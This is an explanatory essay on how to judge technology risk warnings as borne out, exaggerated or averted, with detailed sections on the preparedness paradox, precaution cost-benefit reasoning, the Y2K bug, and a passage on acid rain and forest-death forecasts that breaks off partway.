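# Technology Risk Alarms: Which Were Right, Which Were False, and Which Disasters Were Averted

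## What it means for a warning to be right, wrong or averted

A technology risk alarm is a public warning that a technology, or a hazard of modern life, will cause serious harm. Well-known examples concern pesticides, nuclear power, acid rain, genetically modified crops, pandemic influenza and the Y2K bug, a flaw in how older computers stored dates. Some alarms came true. Others described a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted, and in some cases the danger was real and people removed it in time. It is hard to tell an imaginary danger from one that people removed by looking only at the aftermath, because neither leaves any damage.

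In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere, and that the loss would let through more ultraviolet light and cause many more skin cancers. No such catastrophe followed. The scientists may have exaggerated, or the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out the gases, may have removed the cause before most of the harm arrived. The economist Alex Tabarrok reports, in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox*, that a critic of his work cited the ozone warnings as an example of exaggeration. Tabarrok pointed to the treaty in response. The absence of a catastrophe fits both explanations equally well, so other evidence has to decide between them. Here it favours the treaty, because instruments had already recorded a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica,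 together with the chlorine compounds responsible.

### The possible verdicts

"Right" and "wrong" are too few verdicts for a record like this. Five are more useful.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The harm came, at roughly the size and time of the warning. |
| Exaggerated | The harm was much smaller, or never came, and the response does not account for the difference. |
| Averted | The harm would have come, and the response prevented it. |
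| Not yet testable | The date or the conditions in the warning have not arrived. |
| Denied too long | The hazard was real, and those who could have acted dismissed the warning or delayed. |

A false alarm is the extreme case of exaggeration, a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. A missed warning is a real hazard that people denied, ignored or acted on too late. Calling something a false alarm or an averted disaster makes a claim about what would have happened if nobody had acted on the warning, which nobody can observe directly.

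A single warning can earn several verdicts at once because it usually contains several claims. *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (Harford, 2020) describes the warnings about New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. Newspapers had described weak levees and a quarter of a million stranded people, the federal emergency agency had ranked a major hurricane there among the three most likely American catastrophes, and *National Geographic* had imagined 50,000 people drowned. When Katrina struck in 2005, the levees gave way in more than fifty places and many residents could not or would not leave, so the claims about levees and stranded people were right. The warning was also missed, because the authorities had moved too slowly. The storm killed many hundreds of people, a small fraction of the 50,000 imagined.

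Eleven months before Katrina, Hurricane Ivan headed for New Orleans with winds of 140 miles an hour, and *USA Today* wrote of up to 20 feet of filthy water. The city escaped because Ivan turned aside, not because of any levee or evacuation plan, so the warning was a false alarm about that storm. But it was correct in nearly every respect about the danger to the city. A warning can be wrong about one event and still be right about the underlying hazard, and people who saw Ivan miss could easily have concluded that the city was safer than it was.

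### Forecasts and conditional warnings

How we can judge a warning depends partly on its wording. "The city will flood" is a forecast, and it is wrong if the city stays dry. "The city will flood unless someone raises the levees" is a conditional warning. If someone raises the levees and the city stays dry, that outcome neither confirms nor refutes the warning, because the warning was about what would happen if nobody raised them.

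In March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team of epidemiologists at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if nobody took control measures or changed their behaviour. Britain locked down a week after the team published, so the eventual death toll could not directly confirm or refute the projection, although both critics and defenders tried to use it that way. The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry pointed out in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* that the better a society contains a threat, the less it learns about how bad the threat was.

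People who issue warnings do not always distinguish between a flat forecast and a warning of what will happen unless people act. A flat forecast makes a stronger headline, and warners sometimes add the condition only after the predicted date has passed. Judging a warning fairly requires checking what the warner wrote at the time, including any assumption about how people would respond.

### The preparedness paradox and its neighbours

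The preparedness paradox is that when preparation keeps harm small, people tend to take the small harm as proof that the danger was never serious and the preparation was a waste. The phrase was in use by 1949 and appeared occasionally in writing about military and financial matters until the COVID-19 pandemic brought it into wide use. Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, use the similar phrase "the paradox of preparedness" for nearly the opposite problem, in which organisations fail to act on a credible warning when its timing is uncertain. Their example of such a missed warning is a 2015 report, which Dennis helped to produce, on the exposure of New Zealand's supply chains to a pandemic. Neither the government nor business made noticeable changes.

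The term "prevention paradox" also causes confusion. In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, using heart disease as his example, described how a measure with a large benefit for a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. He developed the thinking behind it in a 1984 lecture, published in 1985 as *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, which separated the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's overall rate of disease. Doctors can look for the people at highest risk and treat them, or they can try to lower everyone's risk a little.

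Invented numbers can illustrate the paradox. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 1 per cent risk of a disease, and another 5,000 each have a 10 per cent risk. The low-risk group will produce 1,000 cases and the high-risk group 500. A measure that cuts everybody's risk by a fifth will prevent 200 cases in the low-risk group and 100 in the high-risk group. But preventing one case requires treating 500 low-risk people, compared with 50 high-risk people. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to treat, and *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* uses it to explain Rose's gap between individual and public benefit. Real data can show the same pattern. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population for 29 years and found that most cases of dementia arose among people at normal risk, while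 most people at high risk never developed it.

The people in Rose's paradox understand their situation correctly. A driver who wears a seat belt every day for forty years and never crashes is right that the belt did nothing for him. In the preparedness paradox, by contrast, the observer wrongly infers from the lack of damage that there was no danger.

The remaining idea, the self-defeating prophecy, comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. It is a prediction that causes the actions that make it false. Merton observed in a 1936 essay that a public prediction becomes a new element in the situation it describes. His example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers. Socialists spread the forecast, workers formed unions partly as a result, and collective bargaining then slowed the trend Marx had predicted. A prediction can defeat itself in this way without misleading anyone.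 The preparedness paradox arises later, when people forget that the prediction led to the actions that made it false.

During the pandemic, "prevention paradox" became a popular name for this forgetting. The virologist Christian Drosten, then one of Germany's best-known scientific voices, used it in that sense in a *Guardian* interview in April 2020, saying that Germans could see their hospitals were coping and did not understand why shops had to close. By June, Philosophy by the Way (2020), a personal blog, had objected that the popular version was a self-defeating prophecy and that Rose had meant something else. Vaccination may have helped shift the term's meaning. Franzkowiak notes in *Präventionsparadox*, a 2026 entry in the glossary of Germany's federal public health institute, that writers on immunisation use the term differently from Rose. As vaccines suppress a disease, people stop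 seeing it, rare side effects begin to look worse than the illness, and uptake falls until outbreaks return.

The German philosopher Markus Gabriel objected to the popular usage in a newspaper piece. CASSIS's *Das Präventionsparadox-Paradox* (2021) summarises his argument that horror forecasts had served to justify grave restrictions on basic rights, and that blaming their failure on the prevention paradox was pseudo-scientific nonsense. He was right to see a danger, because if a warner may credit every quiet outcome to the response, no outcome can count against the warning. But it does not follow that the forecasts were false. The paradox describes an error that people can make, which is not evidence that anyone has made it in a given case. Someone who claims that a disaster was averted needs separate evidence of the danger and of the response's effect.

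In a 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok describes the politics of what he calls the prophet's paradox. When people heed a warning in time, the person who gave it gets little credit because nothing happened, just as a captain gets no thanks for steering around an iceberg. He argues that politicians therefore have more to gain from managing an emergency than from preventing one. Studies of voters provide evidence on this claim. Tabarrok sees the same attitude in pandemic plans, citing the UK's COVID inquiry, which concluded that British planning had focused on coping with the impact of a disease rather than stopping its spread. In the abstract of the full paper, *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), he attributes the weak American response to short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame, and doubts that better leaders would have prevented the disaster.

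### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whoever has to act on a warning must decide before the outcome is known, so it makes little sense to judge the decision by the outcome alone. A simple rule from expected-value reasoning gives a better standard. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss that the response would prevent, and *C* the cost of the response. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Acting costs C, plus the expected harm that still gets through, p × L × (1 − e). Acting is therefore the cheaper course on average when

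p × L × e > C.

Suppose a hazard has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and a $2 billion response would prevent 80 per cent of the damage. The expected saving is 0.1 × $100 billion × 0.8, or $8 billion, four times the cost. If there were a hundred separate hazards with these numbers, on average ninety would never materialise even without a response, so the $180 billion spent on them would prevent no damage. The other ten would cause $1,000 billion in losses without a response, and the $20 billion spent on them would prevent $800 billion of those losses. The $200 billion programme would be worthwhile, although nine in ten of its precautions would look unnecessary afterwards.

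The public record will look worse than that. In the ten real cases, people will see a disaster only a fifth as large as it could have been, and some will conclude that the danger was exaggerated from the start. The share of unneeded precautions could also be higher than nine in ten. With these costs and losses, the response pays for itself at any probability above 2.5 per cent, and at that threshold 39 in 40 precautions would prove unneeded.

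Under the rule, a precaution can also be a mistake even if it worked. If the response had cost $10 billion, it would have been a bad bet at a probability of 0.1, even if the danger turned out to be real and the response prevented most of the harm.

Economists apply the same reasoning to actual policy. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) use estimates of the frequency and severity of pandemics to value vaccine capacity built in advance. They argue that more such capacity before COVID-19 would have saved millions of lives and trillions of dollars by bringing vaccines into use sooner.

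The rule does not distinguish between losses that people can repair and losses that are permanent. If a harm is permanent but people can relax the precaution later, acting early has extra value because it keeps the choice open while evidence comes in. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this formally in 1974. If the precaution is itself hard to undo, the same argument can favour waiting.

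Precautions also do harm, which a budget figure for C can easily miss. *Combating Disease Mongering* revives a caution from Rose, who called the balance of benefit and risk in population-wide measures "worrisome" because everyone is exposed to the side effects but each person has only a small chance of benefiting.

The rule also adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears or receives them. In 2006 Arnold Schwarzenegger, as governor of California, announced a stockpile that was to include 50 million respirator masks and 2,400 portable ventilators. After a deep recession his successor cut the funding, and by the spring of 2020, Harford writes, the stockpile was nowhere to be found. The cut saved taxpayers money at the time but left the risk to patients in the next decade.

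### The precautionary principle

The decision rule needs a value for p, and with a new technology there may be no sound way to get one. The best-known response is the precautionary principle. Its weak form holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Governments adopted a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which is limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. The weak form is compatible with the decision rule, since it forbids treating an uncertain probability as zero. Stronger forms, such as the Wingspread Statement that a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public.

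The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the standard objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a strong version of the principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, including the precaution. Strict testing of new medicines keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for useful ones. A regulator who must avoid any unproven risk can neither approve a drug nor withhold it. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they focus on the vivid risk and overlook the others.

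The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that the principle should apply only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up by choosing the cautious option, and could not accept the possible outcomes of the other options. The threat must also be realistic, so a bare possibility does not trigger the principle. Within those limits, decision-makers can use the principle to choose one course over another, so the charge of paralysis fails. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule against catastrophe in the same book. But many ordinary disputes about technology fall outside Gardiner's conditions, because most new crops and medicines promise gains that people care about a great deal. Someone also has to decide which threats are realistic, which takes evidence about the particular hazard.

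## The Y2K computer bug

The Y2K bug, also called the millennium bug, arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Engineers warned that when 2000 arrived, those programs would treat 00 as 1900. Companies and governments spent perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the flaw. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many of the engineers who did the repairs credit their work for this, but sceptics see it as evidence that most of the work was unnecessary.

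### The fault and the early warnings

The historian Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, explains the fault with a subtraction. To find the age of someone born in 1950, a program with two-digit years subtracts 50 from the current year. In 1999 it calculates 99 − 50 and correctly gets 49, but in 2000 it calculates 00 − 50 and gets −50. The program might then carry on because the age doesn't matter to its task, store the false age and corrupt a database, or stop working. Nobody could tell which would happen without checking the particular system.

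Two-digit years made sense when programmers adopted them. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, recalls in Columbia Engineering's collection of Y2K memories that the standard punch card held about 80 characters, and that many early databases copied the cards' layout. Computer memory was also expensive. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that as a young programmer he had been proud of saving space by leaving the 19 out of years, and that it had never occurred to him that his programs would last more than a few years. A US federal standard of 1968 and a national standard of 1971 then permitted two-digit years.

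In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer published what Loeb identifies as the first warning. Commenting on the new standards, he urged "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 he wrote more specifically that a program "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". Both warnings were modest and correct, but they had little effect.

Some managers refused to listen to warnings even from their own staff. Ross Anderson, later a computer security researcher at Cambridge, was working for a bank in 1986 when his boss noticed that its new accounting software used two-digit years and would begin to fail in 1999. Anderson (1999) recounts in *The Millennium Bug* that senior managers were furious because the board had already approved the system. His boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs. The problem gained wider attention only after *Computerworld* published an article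 by the Canadian programmer Peter de Jager in 1993 under the headline "Doomsday 2000".

### The repairs and what they cost

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes the main repairs. Martyn Thomas led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international Y2K services for several years in the 1990s, so he knew the work well and had a professional stake in it.

The most thorough repair was date expansion, in which programmers rewrote every two-digit year with four digits. This removed the ambiguity permanently, but all the programs, files and databases that exchanged dates had to change together. Windowing was cheaper because programmers left the stored dates unchanged and added a rule for reading them, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. With that rule, 00 − 50 becomes 2000 − 1950, which gives 50. But two connected systems with different rules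 could read the same date as different years, and each rule fails for dates after its window ends.

Many companies replaced the whole system instead. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it earned them more, and customers tended to add new features, so projects ran late and were tested less thoroughly. Thomas describes an Australian utility that could no longer issue accurate bills or collect direct debits after a badly managed replacement. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. A faulty Y2K repair at the Pentagon also stopped the processing of satellite intelligence for two and a half hours on the night of the date change.

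The alternative to searching for faults in advance was "fix on failure", which means repairing them only once they appear. Businesses handle most software bugs this way, and much of the dispute over Y2K is about how many systems they could safely have left unchecked until something failed.

Thomas gives a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the figure is "not well evidenced". Several of the rival estimates appear in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Another comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing and World Bank funding.

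| Estimate by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private sector, worldwide | about $200 billion |
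| International Data Corporation | Worldwide | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | Worldwide | $500 billion |

Nobody knows how much was spent on Y2K, so it is impossible to say precisely how much of the money was wasted. Cost estimates for the United States alone differ by more than a factor of two, and the highest world figure comes from a journalist. Organisations had no common method of counting, and many assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. The totals also include new equipment that companies would have bought a few years later anyway.

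### What the tests found

The best evidence that the danger was real comes from tests, because engineers could set a clock forward and watch what an unrepaired system would do. In 1997 Chrysler shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked up and nobody could enter or leave, and the time clocks used for payroll stopped working. British officials found a fault that would have prevented the Rapier anti-aircraft missile from firing. Visa found that about a tenth of card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999.

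The food company Kraft tested 832 of the programmable controllers that ran its factories. Of these, 83 used dates, and 4 per cent of those 83, or roughly three, had a fault. But Kraft classed every controller as critical, because if it could not confirm that food had cooked properly, it had to stop the process and throw the food away. It could not identify the faulty controllers without testing the others too.

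Thomas also reports that in mid-1998 a Swedish utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and that they shut the reactor down because they failed to recognise the date. He takes the story from a website, not from the utility or the Swedish regulator, so it deserves less weight than the Kraft figures. Even if it is accurate, shutting down was the safe response, and the danger it suggests is a loss of electricity on a winter night rather than a nuclear accident.

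A shutdown at an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996 showed what an undiscovered date fault could do. The plant's control software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year and shut everything down, which caused expensive damage to equipment and delayed production. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard what had happened and switched to manual control, which saved millions of dollars.

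Some faults remained after the repairs. In the United States, Medicare payments ran late, credit card machines rejected valid cards, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if the film had been rented for a hundred years. The Senate committee counted hundreds of reported problems but no serious disruption. The true number must be higher, since companies had no reason to publicise faults they could quietly repair. The committee noticed that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had described many there.

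The most alarming claim on Thomas's list is that 15 nuclear reactors shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. He cites a news story that has since disappeared from its website. The main text of the Senate committee's report mentions only "non-safety-related problems" at one nuclear power plant abroad, and the Cooperation Center reported no serious disruption of critical services anywhere. Unless the nuclear regulators confirm the 15 shutdowns, the claim should not count as evidence for either side.

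The worst well-documented harm happened in Britain. Nine hospitals used a laboratory program called PathLAN, which had worked for ten years but began to miscalculate women's dates of birth in January 2000. Because a mother's age affects her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for the condition. Laboratories told women at high risk that they needed no further testing. The error was discovered after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with Down's syndrome.

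Beyond its human cost, this case shows that fix on failure depends on somebody noticing the failure. People notice a locked door or a dead card machine at once, but PathLAN kept producing results that looked normal.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin was publicly sceptical about the Y2K threat before 1 January 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, but argues that most of the money was wasted and that fixing systems only when they failed would have been enough for all but a few critical ones.

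Quiggin's main evidence is the experience of countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around New Year. Eastern European governments had more urgent worries and largely ignored the bug, and Western countries made plans to withdraw diplomats. None of these places suffered noticeable trouble. Quiggin rightly says that a lack of computers cannot explain Italy's escape, though it might explain a very poor country's.

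Quiggin also argues that the experience of 1999 should have settled the matter in advance. Many programs look ahead, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so some faults had to appear before 2000. The consultancy Gartner, which had done much to publicise the bug, expected 35 per cent of failures in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during the rest of that year, which implied a little under twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Reportedly, no critical system had failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

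The absence of critical failures in 1999 does not fully support Quiggin's conclusion. If such failures occurred at an average rate of three a year, about one year in twenty would still have none, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six in 2000. Large organisations had also finished many of their repairs by then, so the lack of failures was partly the result of the work Quiggin was questioning. His argument is stronger as a case against the additional money that organisations spent late in 1999, and as evidence against a general collapse, which five or six critical failures worldwide would not cause.

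Some Y2K failures did occur in 1999. Shortly before New Year, card machines that HSBC had supplied to British shops began rejecting cards because the machines looked four working days ahead, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. In its final report of March 2000, the US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had led the federal effort, cited surveys in which more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already experienced Y2K faults. The public had heard about almost none of them. The Council concluded that firms could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing anybody. It used this to explain why so few small firms had reported trouble after the date, and Quiggin pointed out that this amounted to saying that fix on failure had worked.

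Quiggin blames the spending on the incentives of people inside organisations, not on a conspiracy by consultants. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get modest credit for saving money and a great deal of blame if anything broke. Recommending a check of everything carried almost no risk, because the manager could credit the checking if nothing broke. The risk of lawsuits made this worse, since an American jury could easily understand the bug and would have little sympathy for a company that knew about it and chose to wait. Nobody was likely to sue a company for spending too much, and nobody did after the date passed.

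Other evidence supports the idea that people were protecting themselves. By 1997 most audit firms in Britain had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof of Y2K readiness. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock, so that customers would have to upgrade. Anderson found that lawyers had drafted suppliers' letters of reassurance so carefully that the letters promised nothing. The US Congress thought the threat of litigation serious enough to pass two laws about it, but the one meant to discourage frivolous lawsuits came only in July 1999, when most of the work was well under way.

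Lawsuits cannot explain the whole pattern, though. Quiggin thought the overreaction was worst in English-speaking countries, partly because their legal systems rely heavily on such suits. But Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands are not common-law countries, yet Sweden had the highest spending of the 50 countries in the Cooperation Center's index, and some analysts believed the other two spent as much per head as the United States. An incentive to overspend also does not show that people overspent, since a manager afraid of blame will pay for necessary repairs too.

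### Why late starters escaped

Defenders of the repairs can answer the Italian example by arguing that Italy benefited from work done elsewhere. According to the article on Y2K in The Conversation, software makers distributed their corrections worldwide, so even firms that had done nothing benefited. Late starters also had much better tools. In 1996 repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 a line, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools brought it down to a few cents. Engineers had also learned which kinds of equipment were worth checking, and shared the results.

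Italy also did more than its reputation suggested. The Cooperation Center divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems. The United States spent about $195 a line and Italy about $97. Because tools were much cheaper by then, Italy could have done a comparable amount of repair with half the money.

This comparison, however, understates the gap between Italy and the United States because it leaves out all US spending before 1999. The $195 figure is based on US spending of $34 billion that year, about a quarter of the $134 billion that the same research firm, International Data Corporation, estimated in total. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, the overall gap was about eight to one. The Center argued that countries differed less than critics supposed, but its index, which also adjusted for the number of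 automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

Quiggin also argues that copying from abroad should not have helped much if the job really required people to check vast numbers of individual devices, and that if copying did work, Australia could have waited and copied too. The first point is overstated, because a correction to a widely sold program works equally well in any country, although it would not have repaired software that an Italian bank had written for itself. The second point is stronger, especially for a medium-sized country late in the decade, but somebody had to develop the tools. Waiting turned out to be cheaper, but few people had reason to expect that, because in 1996 the experts were predicting that delay would make the work more expensive.

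Comparing countries therefore doesn't fully settle the dispute, as is often the case when unprepared places can benefit from others' preparations.

### A survey that came before the date

Anderson's study of Cambridge University avoids both this difficulty and hindsight, because he finished it on 11 December 1999. He had no record of dismissing the problem. In 1996 he had bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well, partly because of the possibility of chaos.

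In July 1998 he gave university staff his estimates of what might happen to Britain, which he considered typical of engineers working on the problem:

- a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours;
- a 15 per cent chance of lesser but still significant disruption, such as the loss of utilities in some regions;
- a 60 per cent chance of indirect harm from business failures abroad;
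- a 20 per cent chance of no measurable economic damage.

He meant the first figure only as an order of magnitude, small but large enough to justify a contingency plan. These were also forecasts for a country already making repairs, so they don't give the probability of disaster if nobody had done anything, which is necessary for weighing the costs and benefits.

The university then checked its systems. Its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges ran hospital equipment, particle accelerators, kitchens, offices and even an aerial photography unit, so they were a fair sample of small and medium-sized organisations. Most of their systems were fine. Most of the faulty ones only needed their date reset by hand after New Year, and others would print a wrong date that no user cared about. The university had to discard a few, including some laboratory counters, two door-entry systems and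 three intruder alarms. Departments also made opportunistic requests, including one for a new staff-room microwave oven.

Anderson concluded that none of the bugs found so far would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. For example, a failed door-entry system could be replaced with an ordinary metal lock in half an hour. He thought that the typical small business owner who was doing nothing about the bug was behaving rationally, and that most of the university's effort had been wasted.

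The university still needed some repairs. Some of its most expensive machines, including its medical scanners, would have failed without corrections from their manufacturers. Anderson was not surprised that the manufacturers supplied these, since customers would otherwise have sued. The legal pressure that Quiggin blames for waste therefore also led to some of the repairs that made it safe for smaller organisations to wait. Cambridge also did not run a power grid or a stock exchange, so the survey's results may not apply to such systems. Anderson still thought it possible that a large company, perhaps a bank, would collapse, although none is known to have done so.

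### Separate verdicts

For critical systems in large organisations, the warning was right and the repairs averted real harm. Engineers found faults in working equipment, and large financial systems constantly calculated with dates. The Cooperation Center thought that many business systems would have stopped completely without repair. Even Quiggin, the leading sceptic, now accepts part of this. *Y2K*, his look back after 25 years, excludes critical systems that depend on exact timing from his case for waiting. In the comments below the article, a former engineer of laboratory software described finding faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin agreed that programmers in such organisations had done necessary work, but maintained that the same approach had wasted many others' time and money.

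It is much less certain how much harm the repairs averted. The Senate committee judged that the whole effort was justified because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 made the risk of inaction too great. That is a reasonable standard for the decision to start, but it does not show that every later dollar was well spent. Neither the committee nor the President's Council tried to compare costs and benefits properly. Australia's official account was only 17 pages long, though the programme had supposedly cost A$12 billion.

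The warning to small firms was exaggerated. Governments urged them to check everything, and Britain set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized businesses find and fix the bug. Anderson's survey indicated beforehand that most of them could cope, and the lack of widespread failures afterwards was consistent with this. Fixing systems only after they failed was the sensible policy for most small businesses, though there were exceptions, such as a firm that depended on one expensive machine.

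The predictions of collapse were false alarms. In March 1998, *Year 2000 Recession?*, by the American economist Yardeni (1998), told readers to prepare for the worst. That June, Senator Robert Bennett, chair of the Senate committee, said he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a worldwide recession. More extreme writers predicted the end of modern society. Their argument depended on embedded systems, the chips built into equipment such as lifts, pumps and power stations, which often cannot be repaired without replacing the equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of these chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had brought the figure down to 0.001 per cent. Even the chips counted as failures usually put a wrong date in a record rather than interrupting service.

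Repairs cannot explain most of that difference, because the original projection was wrong about the chips. Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat. Some wanted to sell equipment or newspapers, some belonged to religious or survivalist sects, and others believed only a frightening story would make organisations act.

Many officials had become calmer well before New Year. By early 1999 the Senate committee expected no major or lasting breakdown of essential services in the United States. By November, according to *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, 1999), the federal government had finished work on 99 per cent of its critical systems, and John Koskinen, the chairman of the President's Council, was telling Congress that power, telephones and banking would make the transition successfully. Their forecasts for the United States were about right, but they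 were mistaken in continuing to expect the worst effects abroad, in countries whose computers and repairs they knew much less about.

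## Acid rain and the dying forests

Acid rain is rain, snow or fog that carries sulphuric and nitric acid, mostly from burning coal and oil. Unlike Y2K, which had a fixed date, acid rain did its damage gradually over decades. The public argument in the 1980s combined three separate claims. Scientists warned that lakes and streams were turning acid and losing their fish. In West Germany, some researchers predicted that forests across Central Europe would soon die, a prospect known as *Waldsterben*, or "forest death". American power companies warned that controlling the pollution would be extremely expensive.

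### How the acid forms and what it does

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when they burn. The heat of furnaces and engines also combines nitrogen and oxygen from the air into nitrogen oxides. These gases react in the atmosphere to form sulphuric and nitric acid, which may come down a long way from the chimney. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, the American economists Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) partly blame efforts to meet local air quality standards in the 1970s, when power companies built more than 400 tall chimneys that sent the gases tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

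Researchers first identified acid rain in North America at Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire. According to Driscoll and Fakhraei, who edited a review of the work there, rain and snow had an average pH of 4.2 in 1964–65, compared with about 5.2 in unpolluted conditions. A one-point drop in pH means ten times more acidity, so the rain and snow were about ten times as acidic as they would have been without pollution.

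Soil particles hold calcium and magnesium loosely on their surfaces, where roots can take them up. Acid displaces these nutrients, and water washes them into streams. Some rocks weather fast enough to replace the loss, but thin soils over hard rock run short of them. By one estimate, the soil at Hubbard Brook lost more than half its available calcium in about 70 years. Acid also releases aluminium from the soil in a form that is toxic to fish. Together, acid and aluminium upset the balance of salt and water in a fish's blood. Red blood cells burst, the blood thickens, and the strain can cause a fatal heart attack. Spring snowmelt is especially dangerous because it can send a large amount of acid into a stream within days.

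### The lakes and the ten-year study

The warning about lakes was right in the places most exposed to acid rain. In the mid-1980s, researchers surveyed 1,469 lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York State. They found that 27 per cent were chronically acidic, meaning they had no capacity left to neutralise acid, and 346 had no fish. The lakes' chemistry suggested that sulphate from the air was the main cause of the acidity. Some of the fishless lakes may never have held fish, but Driscoll and Fakhraei cite experiments and field observations showing that acidification eliminated even the acid-tolerant brook trout from some waters.

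It was less clear how serious the problem was nationally. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research programme, later named the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), in which several federal agencies studied the causes and effects of acid rain. J. Laurence Kulp, who directed the programme for part of the decade, was sceptical that the damage was severe. His *Acid Rain* lists the suspected effects at the outset as damage to waters, crops, forests, buildings, visibility and human health.

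NAPAP's 1987 interim assessment caused a dispute. Its summary described the effects on crops and forests as negligible or absent and said that few lakes had turned acid. According to *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism*, a news article in *Science*, the summary gave the impression that there was little to worry about. *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, noted that environmentalists attacked the assessment and that its findings supported the Reagan administration's case against expensive action.

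Reason's *No Pap* (1990) pointed out that NAPAP's final findings included results unwelcome to both sides. Industry had denied that its pollution was to blame, but NAPAP concluded that sulphur and nitrogen pollution caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams. But only 4 per cent of the sampled lakes were acidic, and the researchers found no evidence of harm to crops. The programme had cost about $500 million.

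Sceptics soon cited these results as proof that the whole alarm had been exaggerated. Reason's *Acid Test* (1992) championed Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on the study and called acid rain a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. The article also complained that Congress had ignored NAPAP. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* instead presented the programme as a model of cooperation between science and government that had led to the 1990 law.

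Krug's description was fair for the country as a whole, but it does not refute the warning about the Adirondacks. Many lakes lie on rock or soil that neutralises acid, so the national average can be low even when a sensitive region is severely damaged. The Adirondack survey also included ponds as small as 0.2 hectares. Counting acidic lakes could not show how much calcium the surrounding soils had lost, and that loss is now one of the main obstacles to recovery.

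### The forest forecasts

In October 1981 Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, told a Hamburg newspaper that the first large forests would die within five years and were beyond saving. The botanist Otto Kandler, a leading critic of such claims, recounts others in *The air pollution/forest decline connection*. Advocates of the theory expected sick spruces and pines to need felling within three years, and the spruces and silver firs of the Black Forest to die within ten. In 1983 the German Board of Forest Economy predicted that foresters would have to cut an extra 10 million cubic metres of timber the following year, about a fifth of the normal harvest.

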